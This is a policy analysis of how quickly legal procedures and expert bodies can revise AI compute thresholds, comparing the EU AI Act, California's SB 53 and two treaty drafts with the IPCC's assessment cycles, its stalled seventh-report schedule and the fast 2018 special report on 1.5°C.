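Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so by delegated act, which lets it change certain details of a law without a new one. This is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text was not published until July 2024, according to the European Parliament's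 *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission first consults experts from every member state, then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can enter into force sooner if both say they won't object. If neither responds, the new threshold takes effect, whereas an emergency change under Scher and colleagues' draft would lapse.

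The European Commission decides when a change is "necessary", and it has no fixed date for a review. The threshold could be raised or lowered, although the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, which suggests raising it.

The Commission has had this power since August 2024, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. Earlier that year, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported that as of April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, including parts of Article 97, but left Article 51 unchanged.

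A change to the AI Act's compute threshold doesn't look close. The European Commission appointed a scientific panel in June 2026 to advise on enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the work the panel discussed in November, which covered model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but not the threshold.

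Bertuzzi dates the EU's threshold to 2023, so it is now about three years old. The Article 97 procedure accounts for very little of that time, as the Commission hasn't yet used it to revise the threshold. The delay may be partly because companies want to know in advance which rules apply to them, and Bertuzzi describes a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable.

An outdated threshold also matters less in the EU than it would under a treaty. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It can therefore deal with an unusually efficient model without changing the threshold. This power wouldn't help enforce a cap, which has to stop a model before anyone trains it.

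### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must review new evidence every year and recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, including this threshold. It must consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the reviews have probably not changed anything yet.

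Only the legislature can change the threshold, by amending the law, and it can ignore the department's recommendations or act without waiting for them. California has set how often officials review the threshold, which the EU hasn't, but it leaves the decision to the legislature, which is slower to act than the department.

### The shortest time from evidence to a binding change

The table estimates how quickly each procedure could turn new evidence into a binding number if everyone involved cooperated.

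| Text | Who can change the threshold | Required review | Shortest time to a binding change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Unclear until the parties create an agency | At least once a year | Not set; probably a year or more if states must ratify the change |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency | Director-General, for thirty days | None | The same day |
| Scher and colleagues, ordinary | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Whole agreement every three years | Not set; perhaps one or two months |
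| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None | About six months |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yearly recommendations | About a year |

The EU estimate assumes that the Commission takes three months to assess the evidence, draft the act and consult national experts. The objection period then adds three months, or six if Parliament or the Council extends it. If both immediately said they would not object, the process could take little more than three months.

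A California law usually takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. If the department made a recommendation on 1 January 2027 and the legislature acted on it that year, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. The legislature can make a law take effect immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. In either case, the evidence would already be some weeks or months old when the department reported, which adds to the delay between the evidence and the new threshold.

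The estimate for the ordinary procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft is the least certain. That estimate allows a few weeks for the technical body to test models and a few more for the two governments to respond. The draft does not require the governments to respond that fast, and they would be negotiating about a technology in which they compete.

At a halving time of eight months, a cap with a tenfold margin could absorb a delay of six months or a year, so the legal steps are fast enough at moderate rates of progress if someone starts them in time. Only Miotti's draft and the California law require an annual review of the threshold, and neither requires a decision. At the fastest estimated pace, 60-fold a year, progress would use up most of a tenfold margin during a six-month procedure, and only the emergency power would be quick enough.

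### When lowering the cap stops working

Even a procedure that always set the right threshold on time would eventually fail, because governments can monitor only fairly large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that a cluster of this size would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is enforceable partly because few people would run a secret project for two years to reach it.

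If governments lowered the cap to 10^23, the same unmonitored cluster could reach it in about 73 days. With a halving time of eight months, a cap that started at 10^24 would have to fall to 10^23 after about 27 months and to 10^22 after about 53 months. The cluster could reach 10^22 in a week, so governments would then have to reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters as well. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible next limit, but they expect inspectors to have trouble finding clusters of fewer than 100, so the agreement would depend more on finding easily hidden hardware as the cap fell.

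Developers might also combine many small clusters over the internet, a method called distributed training. Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Skilled operators could evade detection by the providers, and lower limits on clusters would make monitoring more intrusive.

Barnett also classifies the ways governments could lose control by how hard they are to reverse. Untracked chips are difficult to recover, but continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to undo, presumably because governments can't withdraw a method that people already know. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

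### Restricting research to slow the revisions

Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research on training methods that greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop it. It would also restrict research on distributed training outside monitored facilities and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

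The list of approved techniques supports the ban, because a developer who secretly discovered a better method couldn't use it in a declared run above 10^22 FLOP. The draft defines training methods to include selecting and generating data, so the restrictions could also cover improvements in those areas.

If the restrictions doubled the halving time from eight months to sixteen, each threshold could stay in force for about twice as long. Governments willing to tolerate a fourfold drift could wait 32 months from the date of the evidence, instead of 16, before revising the threshold. Nobody has tried such a ban on AI research, so the size of the effect is unknown.

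A ban that stopped most research could still fail because of one discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would use up most of a tenfold margin at once. The Director-General could lower the cap the same day, but only if the technical body knew about the discovery.

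Checking compliance would be hard but perhaps not hopeless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Large secret projects would probably attract attention, but a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might not. Barnett points out that states may also refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes. Even if those programmes were harmless, rival states could not confirm it.

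Interviews and auditors would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 it wasn't obvious that those models could contribute much to developing superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, and an agreement signed now would leave the newer ones in use. Governments might then have to monitor how people use existing models as well as what they train, and Barnett considers monitoring use much harder than restricting training.

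## The full assessment cycle: the sixth report and the stalled schedule of the seventh

No government has signed either treaty draft, so their timetables are guesses. The IPCC has finished six assessment cycles and has 195 member countries. The sixth cycle (AR6) took seven years and five months, from October 2015 to March 2023. The seventh (AR7) began in July 2023, and governments still haven't agreed when its three main reports should appear.

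### One report from start to approval

Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change. The table gives the date of each step of its AR6 report. All dates except the first come from the IPCC's *Strategic Planning Schedule AR6* (2017).

| Step | Planned date | Months into the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Governments elect a new Bureau | October 2015 | 0 |
| Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting | May 2017 | 19 |
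| The Panel approves the outline | September 2017 | 23 |
| The Bureau selects the authors | Early 2018 | About 28 |
| Authors meet for the first time | June 2018 | 32 |
| Authors meet for the second time | January 2019 | 39 |
| Experts review the first draft | 2019 | 39 to 46 |
| Authors meet for the third time | August 2019 | 46 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 2019–2020 | 46 to 56 |
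| Authors meet for the fourth time | June 2020 | 56 |
| Governments comment on the final draft | Before the approval session | 56 to 66 |
| Governments approve the summary | April 2021 | 66 |

Governments approved the report in August 2021, four months late and 70 months into the cycle. Nearly half of those months had passed before the authors first met. The Panel had spent part of that time on other reports. In April 2016 it agreed to produce three special reports and an update of its methods for counting national emissions, and it settled their outlines before turning to the main assessment.

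The other AR6 reports also ran late. Working Group II, on impacts and adaptation, finished in February 2022 instead of October 2021. Working Group III, on cutting emissions, finished in April 2022 instead of July 2021. The Synthesis Report came out in March 2023, 11 months late, so its account of the physical science was based on a report governments had approved 19 months earlier.

IPCC documents attribute the length of AR6 to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports, according to Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the AR7 dispute. The pandemic can explain at most 11 months, because the January 2017 schedule already allowed six and a half years. The three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice, help explain why the Panel took 23 months to approve an outline. Each also went through its own drafts, reviews and approval session while the main reports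 were being prepared.

### Each cycle has taken longer than the last

The next table uses the dates that Carbon Brief gives for all seven cycles.

| Cycle | Start | Time to agree a schedule | From schedule to last working group report | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | 7 months | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 10 months |
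| Third | September 1997 | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 5 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 6 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 1 year 5 months | 4 years 6 months | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | 1 year 11 months | 4 years 7 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Not agreed after 3 years 5 months | – | About 6 years 5 months (planned) |

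Most of the increase in cycle length since the third cycle has come in the writing and reviewing, after governments had agreed a schedule. One likely reason is the growing amount of research. Haiti's delegate told a session in 2025 that the number of documents to assess doubles with each cycle.

If a rule depends on fresh evidence, the gap between two reports on the same subject matters more than the length of a cycle. Working Group I published in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013 and 2021, and the last gap was almost eight years. If its next report appears in May 2028, as most proposals assume, the current gap will be six years and nine months. A compute threshold revised at that interval would drift about 1,100-fold between revisions, at a halving time of eight months.

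### A full assessment or a series of shorter reports

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries assess their collective progress on climate change every five years in an exercise called the global stocktake. The first ended at the COP28 summit in Dubai in 2023 and drew on AR6. The second ends at COP33 in November 2028.

A five-year stocktake and a seven-year assessment cycle can't stay aligned. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, cites an IPCC paper on three remedies that the Panel considered in 2017: shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and issuing special reports aimed at the stocktake. A task group studied the question but ended in deadlock.

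In January 2024, at a session in Istanbul, governments chose a full assessment for AR7 over a series of shorter special reports. According to the IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026), they agreed to produce three working group reports in sequence, one special report on cities, two methodology reports by 2027 and a Synthesis Report by late 2029. They didn't set the months for the working group reports and asked the Bureau to propose them.

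A series of special reports might have suited a fast-moving subject better. Each could have come out when it was ready, so governments with an urgent question wouldn't have had to wait for the rest. With three very large reports, a decision about dates affects almost everything the IPCC produces, which gives governments more reason to fight over the schedule.

### Six sessions without an agreement

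Governments have failed to agree on the schedule at six sessions in a row, counting Istanbul. In Sofia in the summer of 2024, they disagreed about whether to align the reports with the UN climate talks and ran out of time.

In Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, delegations approved the outlines of the three reports and told the working groups to start recruiting authors. The talks produced two possible schedules, one close to the existing plan and one running into early 2029, but neither won consensus. The session overran by more than 30 hours. Many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*.

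The IPCC selected the authors in August 2025, and they first met in Paris that December, 29 months into the cycle. Writing therefore began slightly earlier than in AR6, even though nobody knew when the cycle would end.

*Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025), written for the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, gives the fullest account of the October 2025 session in Lima. The Bulletin reports from inside the closed meetings. The co-chairs of the working groups proposed to hold the three approval sessions in May, June and July 2028. After objections, they moved the second to July and the third to September, and lengthened some of the review periods. Many governments accepted this, and Grenada's delegate called it "a compromise of a compromise". India and Saudi Arabia wanted to finish in 2029. The IPCC's chair, Jim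 Skea, warned that the Panel might be left planning one year at a time, which he described as everyone's "worst option", and the Panel then planned only for 2026.

Governments meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 couldn't even agree on how to continue the talks. Skea had left the schedule off the agenda because he saw no flexibility, but India, Saudi Arabia and others insisted on adding it. They then supported a task group that would work on the schedule between sessions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), opposition to the task group came mainly from countries that wanted the reports in 2028, including Panama, Chile, the Netherlands and Norway. Several thought the co-chairs' proposal should be the basis for any talks. Others had objected that many small island states were absent because they hadn't expected the subject to come up. Skea closed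 the item without a decision.

At the next session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, negotiators produced seven options and reduced them to four, which Bomzan lists with their approval dates.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Reports ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
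| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 is the co-chairs' compromise from Lima, and option 3 draws on proposals from Saudi Arabia and India. They have the same month for Working Group I but differ by nine months for Working Group II and ten months for Working Group III. By then, governments had argued over the schedule for almost three years.

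Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reported that Skea suspended the session on its last evening with no schedule or budget for the rest of the cycle, which he called a "profound disappointment". The schedule and budget disputes had become linked because some countries objected to budgets that seemed to favour one schedule. In Lima, Saudi Arabia had asked the Panel not to take note of forecast budgets in case they prejudged the dates.

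The session resumed online in early December 2026, when the IPCC was close to losing its authority to spend. Without an approved budget, the secretariat can't use its existing funds for author meetings or plenary sessions, according to a Chilean delegate's post quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session. Governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and put off the schedule again. They will return to it at the next in-person plenary, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

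More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections, unreliable electricity and time differences would make an online session difficult. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

### The case for more time

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most strongly for later dates, with support from China, South Africa, Algeria and others. Much of their case concerns the work of preparing each government's combined comments. With three reports in production at once, a small national team may be commenting on one draft while preparing to approve another report and attending UN climate talks. China also reported serious difficulty coordinating its reviews, so the problem isn't limited to small teams.

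In Lima, these countries turned the complaint into specific rules, which Third World Network, a group of non-governmental observers, recorded:

- Governments should never have to review drafts from two working groups at the same time, or review any draft during an approval session.
- The IPCC should hold no plenary during UN climate negotiations.
- Authors should have a month between the end of a review and their next meeting.
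- The final drafts, at least those of Working Groups II and III, should get at least three months for preparation and review.
- Governments should then have at least two months to prepare for the approval session.

The co-chairs' revised schedule met some of these demands but still finished in 2028, with overlapping reviews.

Their other main concern is whose research the reports will include. Scientists in poorer countries face more obstacles to publishing in academic journals, so a later literature cut-off would give them more time to publish. Kenya's delegation called a realistic schedule "a great equalizer", and Patricia Nying'uro, the country's official contact for the IPCC, said the current schedule leaves developing countries too little time to do research and publish it.

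These governments also deny that the IPCC has to serve the stocktake. India pointed out in Lima that no IPCC rule requires the panel to meet that deadline, and Saudi Arabia argued that the IPCC has a broader mandate. India added in Bangkok that even if AR7 were ready in 2027, no working group report from the following cycle could be finished in time for the third stocktake in 2033. If that is right, rushing AR7 would align the reports with only one stocktake. Russia suggested that countries could postpone the stocktake or use whichever reports were finished.

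### The case for 2028

Most governments that have spoken favour finishing the reports in time for the stocktake. They include the EU's larger members, many small island states and some of the poorest countries. They deny that this schedule is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis argued that AR7 can be shorter than AR6 because it has fewer special reports. Luxembourg said the fair comparison is with AR5, since the pandemic delayed AR6.

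The dates mostly support them. The AR6 plan allowed 34 months from the first author meeting to the approval of Working Group I's report, and an average of about 30 months for the other two. Under option 1, Working Group I would have only 29 months, but Working Group II would have 31 and Working Group III 33. The two reports in dispute would therefore get slightly more time than the AR6 plan allowed, but less than the roughly three years their AR6 counterparts took.

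The AR6 comparison is less helpful on governments' workload. The AR6 plan left about three months between approval sessions, while option 1 leaves two. Governments have worked at this pace before, though with less literature to assess, when they approved the three reports of the fourth cycle in February, April and May 2007.

Supporters of 2028 also claim that a longer schedule would make the IPCC less inclusive. IPCC authors are volunteers, and Joy Pereira, a co-chair of Working Group III, warned that a long process could cause them to lose interest. Sweden added that a later cut-off would give them more studies to read. The co-chairs planned for the Working Group II and III reviews to overlap so that experts could see both drafts together. Several small island states with tiny delegations said they could manage the proposed dates. That weakens the claim that the schedule is impossible for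 small countries, but a country like Kenya could still face an extra burden.

They want the deadline mainly so that the reports can influence the stocktake. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that AR6 authors took part in the first stocktake and could contradict governments that played down the gap between their pledges and the 1.5°C goal. The Netherlands said that publishing after the second stocktake would make AR7 much less relevant to policy.

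Even the early dates are late for the second stocktake, which began collecting information in November 2026 and runs its technical assessment from June 2027 to June 2028. Under option 1, only Working Group I would finish before the technical assessment ends, and the other two reports could inform only the political talks that follow. Matti Goldberg of the Woodwell Climate Research Center, a former UN climate official, thinks some countries would refuse to consider those two reports because there would be too little time to read such large documents. He still expects publication in 2028 to put more pressure on governments to make ambitious commitments.

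Some people accuse the governments blocking the timeline of stalling. France's government complained of attempts to "arbitrarily slow down" publication. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025), Lisa Schipper, an AR6 author, called the refusal to set a deadline a tactic for playing down climate science. In the same article, Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, said she thought the blocking governments had genuine concerns about equity in climate modelling and about co-chairs who hadn't engaged enough with their proposals. But she also suspected that they used practical complaints, such as holidays during review periods, to cover reasons they wouldn't give in public.

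Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, also sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns, which seems the most reasonable reading. Saudi Arabia and Russia export large amounts of oil and gas and have an obvious interest in a weaker stocktake, but that interest doesn't explain Kenya's position. Kenya has consistently complained about the burden of reviews.

If staffing is the main obstacle, more funding might help as much as more time. In Lima, governments discussed paying for a second delegate from each developing country, either at approval sessions only or at all sessions. Most of the developing countries that spoke wanted it for all sessions, but the Panel put off the decision. It may struggle to afford either option, since the secretariat warned in Bangkok that the IPCC's trust fund would run out by the end of 2028 on its current path.

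### Who benefits when nobody agrees

The IPCC decides by consensus, so a proposal with majority support can fail for years. In Bangkok, India's delegate said, in a separate argument about meeting records, that under consensus it doesn't matter how many countries spoke for or against a position. The consensus rule did little harm in earlier cycles because governments treated the schedule as routine and left the details to the co-chairs. The rules already gave the Panel the final decision on the schedule, and in AR7 some governments began to use that power.

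The stocktake deadline didn't force a decision either. At COP28, countries invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with future stocktakes, but an invitation from another body doesn't bind the Panel. Under its own principles, the Panel should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings only "to the extent possible". Supporters of 2028 read this as a reason to meet the deadline, and opponents could answer that meeting it was not possible. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it required a yearly decision on a compute threshold but relied on a separate scientific body that set its own dates by consensus.

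Delay also favoured countries that wanted the reports to come after the stocktake, because they could get much of what they wanted just by withholding consent. Skea had said in April 2026 that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed a schedule by the end of the year. Governments deferred the question in December, which has probably made options 1 and 4 unworkable, even though no government had to win support for later dates.

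Work on the seventh report continued. Each year the Panel approved the next set of author meetings, and the IPCC (2025) scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August to October 2026. Skea said in April 2026 that the science "has not been held up". Planning one year at a time worked because the rival schedules were nearly identical until 2027. That year they diverge, and the working groups need firm dates for reviews and meetings.

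Planning year by year also causes problems before that point. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said the uncertainty was stressful for authors and for scientists who wanted to submit research. Without an approval date there is no firm literature cut-off, so researchers can't tell whether a study will be ready in time. This would be a bigger problem for a body that assessed AI, because moving the cut-off by a few months could exclude a generation of models.

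Governments failed to agree on dates for 35 months, from the Istanbul session to the December 2026 deferral. At a halving time of eight months, a cap with a tenfold margin would have gone out of date in 27 months. Even the gap between the earliest and latest dates for Working Group III, ten months, is more than a third of those 27 months.

The parties to a compute treaty could avoid this dispute by writing the review dates into the treaty, as Miotti's draft does for its yearly conference. But fixed dates wouldn't remove the underlying objections. India said in Bangkok that the IPCC hadn't taken developing countries' concerns seriously during AR6, and that this had made the reports harder to approve. Governments that felt rushed by a fixed timetable could still refuse to agree on the new threshold.

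## The 2018 special report on 1.5°C

The IPCC can work faster than it has on the seventh assessment. Its best-known fast report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, went from an agreed outline to an approved summary in just under two years, or nearly three years counting from the day governments asked for it. The report followed the same steps as a full assessment. It compares the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming and assesses how countries could keep to the lower figure.

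### From the request to the outline

At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, a target that small island states had campaigned for. Researchers had published little about 1.5°C of warming, so the conference invited the IPCC to report on it in 2018, when countries planned to review their progress.

Governments accepted the invitation four months after it was made, at the Panel's next session in Nairobi in April 2016. They also decided to settle the outline that October and consider the finished report in September 2018, as described in *Information note on the organization of the scoping meeting* by Krug (2016), who chaired the committee that organised the scoping.

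On 22 April the IPCC asked for nominations of experts to draft the outline. It received 610 nominations for 589 people and had chosen 86 of them by 30 June. Most of the 226 people who answered an IPCC questionnaire wanted a short report of five or six chapters. The experts met in Geneva from 15 to 18 August and proposed six chapters. In Bangkok in October, governments approved an outline with five, apparently by merging two of the six, and limited the report to 225 pages.

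By then more than ten months had passed since the Paris conference, and the IPCC hadn't recruited any authors. How long the report took therefore depends on when the count starts.

| Starting point | Date | Months until approval in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris conference invites the IPCC | December 2015 | 34 |
| Panel accepts the invitation | April 2016 | 30 |
| Panel approves the outline | October 2016 | 24 |
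| Authors meet for the first time | March 2017 | 19 |

QUNO's *IPCC presents its Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5C*, written by Quaker observers who attended the approval session, gives a figure of "nearly two years", which fits a count from the outline. A body that had to wait for a request before each review of a compute threshold would need to plan on the longest figure, which counts from the request. If a treaty ordered the reviews in advance, the count could start later.

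### A hundred weeks from authors to approval

Governments adopted a timetable along with the outline. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Products, Outline of the Special Report on 1.5°C* (2016) contains the timetable, which runs for exactly 100 weeks, from the call for author nominations to the last day of the approval session.

| Stage | Planned dates | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating and selecting authors, then waiting for their first meeting | 31 October 2016 to 5 March 2017 | 18 |
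| Writing the first draft, with two author meetings | 6 March to 30 July 2017 | 21 |
| Expert review | 31 July to 24 September 2017 | 8 |
| Writing the second draft, with a third author meeting | 25 September to 31 December 2017 | 14 |
| Expert and government review | 1 January to 25 February 2018 | 8 |
| Writing the final draft, with a fourth author meeting | 26 February to 3 June 2018 | 14 |
| Government review of the summary | 4 June to 29 July 2018 | 8 |
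| Revising the summary | 30 July to 23 September 2018 | 8 |
| Approval session | 24 to 30 September 2018 | 1 |

The three reviews took 24 of the 100 weeks. The authors had 49 weeks to write three drafts. Recruiting them took another 18 weeks, including seven to choose among the nominees.

Working Group I's report in the same cycle had the same number of author meetings and reviews but took 38 months from the first meeting to approval, twice the special report's 19 months. The minimum review periods are the same for both kinds of report, so most of the extra time probably went to writing and revising.

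The IPCC kept very close to the plan. Governments approved the report on 6 October 2018, six days late, and the IPCC released the summary two days later. However, the second review opened a week late and still closed on the planned day, which shortened the reviewers' time but not the authors'. According to the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* page, the review ran from 8 January to 25 February 2018. That is seven weeks, one short of the normal minimum.

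This was a large project despite the short schedule. The IPCC's *Preface* to the report lists 74 authors and 17 Review Editors, chosen from 541 nominees, and another 133 people who contributed text or data. They drew on more than 6,000 published articles. The drafts received 42,001 comments from 796 experts and 65 governments, only a third of the IPCC's members. About 3,600 of these comments came in the last round, leaving some 38,400 on the first two drafts, or about 520 for each author to answer in writing.

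### The age of the newest evidence

Researchers who wanted the report to cover their work had to meet two deadlines, one for submitting a paper to a journal and one for having it accepted. The original plan set these for October 2017 and April 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC Special Report to Scrutinise ‘Feasibility’ of 1.5C Climate Goal* (2016). The IPCC later extended the deadlines to 1 November 2017 and 15 May 2018.

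The final draft was ready about three weeks after the second deadline, and governments approved the summary four months later. By then, the most recently accepted study was almost five months old. The research itself was at least 11 months old, because the first deadline excluded papers submitted after 1 November. Journal peer review took up more than half of those 11 months.

At a halving time of eight months, efficiency would improve 2.6-fold during this 11-month evidence lag. A compute threshold based on evidence that old and replaced every two years would drift about 21-fold before each replacement, compared with eightfold if there were no lag.

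### The approval session in Incheon

More than 500 participants from over 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, on 1 October 2018, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). All three working groups were approving a summary together for the first time. The authors had rewritten the summary in response to governments' comments, but delegates received the new version only the day before the session. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, Egypt, Tanzania and others, complained that it had prepared using the old one. The delegates agreed to work from a version that marked every change, and the authors would explain the changes as they went along.

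Several of the disputes were about how much evidence there was. Saudi Arabia, supported by the United States, China and Belgium, wanted a general statement about gaps in knowledge. The EU replied that such a disclaimer would be unusual in an IPCC report. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of Working Group III, proposed a single sentence saying that the chapters identify the gaps, and delegates accepted it. Delegates also questioned findings that depended on one study. After these objections, a paragraph on species losing their habitat gained a footnote about its source, and a sentence on fish catches now refers to "one global fishery model" instead of several.

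Other arguments were about emphasis. Germany, France and several other countries wanted to restore a passage on how steeply coal use falls if warming stays at 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United States and others objected to singling out one fuel. The final text also covers gas, nuclear power, renewables, and fossil fuels with carbon capture. Saudi Arabia and Egypt wanted more about costs, and a smaller negotiating group wrote two new paragraphs on them during the week.

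The hardest dispute lasted through Friday night and into Saturday. The draft compared the emission cuts that countries had pledged under the Paris Agreement with the cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia and Egypt argued that the pledges fell outside the outline that governments had agreed on in 2016. Many other countries replied that the outline required the comparison. A compromise text mentioned the Paris Agreement without naming the pledges, but Saudi Arabia and Egypt rejected it too.

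Skea then turned to the rules for when consensus fails, which require the meeting to explain differing views and record them on request. He judged that most opinion favoured the compromise and proposed accepting it. The meeting accepted the text and recorded Saudi Arabia's and Egypt's objections in its report. AFP's *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (2018) says that chairs can override one or a few countries in this way but seldom do. Jonathan Lynn, the IPCC's head of communications, told AFP that governments rarely want their name "on the bottom of the page with an asterisk".

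The IPCC therefore applied consensus less strictly to the wording of the summary than it has to the schedule of the seventh assessment. Two determined governments could weaken the text but couldn't block it. Proceeding despite objections might not work for a compute cap. A country loses little when its objection to a sentence about science is recorded and the sentence stays, but it may refuse to obey a new limit it objects to.

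The United States accepted the report but said that acceptance didn't mean it endorsed the findings. Third World Network noted that the US delegation had been very vocal in the negotiations, even though its government planned to leave the Paris Agreement.

### Why the IPCC could work this fast

The special report had a limited subject and could build on earlier work. Its outline called for a concentration on studies published since the fifth assessment, which had come out in 2013 and 2014. The subject was still broad by most standards, covering physical science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions, but the report could leave everything unrelated to 1.5°C for the main reports.

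Unlike in the seventh cycle, governments had also set the report's date before there was anything to dispute. The Paris invitation specified the year, and when the Panel accepted the invitation, it set the month.

The request also came at a good time in the IPCC's assessment cycle. *Rigorous and Relevant* (Provost, 2019), a history of the IPCC's special reports, cites Christopher Field, a former co-chair of Working Group II, as saying that such reports fit only into the middle of a cycle, because the new leadership isn't in place at the start and the main assessment takes everyone's effort at the end. The Paris conference met two months after the IPCC had elected its leaders for the sixth cycle. A request three years later would probably have had to wait.

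Researchers responded quickly. Few publications dealt with 1.5°C before 2015. Provost, citing work by Jasmine Livingston and Markku Rummukainen of Lund University, puts the number at about 25 for 2017 and 215 for 2018. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the report's authors had feared they would have too little to assess and were surprised by the response.

One of the researchers who hurried describes the experience in Springer Nature Communities' *Trick or Treat?*. He and 28 co-authors had worked for a couple of years on a paper about the energy investment needed to meet the Paris goals. He submitted it a few minutes before midnight on 31 October 2017, and the journal accepted it a few days before the May deadline. He found the rush stressful but thought it got the paper finished sooner without lowering its quality.

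A deadline might be less useful for a review of AI training. Climate researchers could rerun their models for 1.5°C and publish the results, but much of the evidence for a compute threshold is in figures that companies keep secret.

### What the speed cost

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes important gaps in the report to its short schedule. One was how much carbon land and oceans absorb, which the IPCC left to two later special reports. Some of the missing material mattered most to poorer countries. Tanzania, Mali, Zambia and Nicaragua asked for a mention of drought in a paragraph on the effects of half a degree of warming, and an author replied that there was too little literature to assess it. Mali and others later objected that a paragraph on drought and heavy rain left out parts of Africa and West Asia, although they said plenty of data on drought existed. The authors replied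 that very little of it compared 1.5°C with 2°C. Peru, Ecuador and Botswana received a similar answer about tropical forests and savannahs.

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to do the missing studies. Still, these exchanges support the case made by Kenya and others for a later literature cut-off in the seventh assessment.

The report's authors also had trouble judging the studies they did have. *Climate Science for Policy?* (Livingston, 2018), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with some of them, found that climate impact researchers coordinate their work less than researchers in some other fields. This made it hard to tell which results were robust. Authors from different disciplines had to resolve their differences before they could answer the question together, but they thought the effort was worthwhile.

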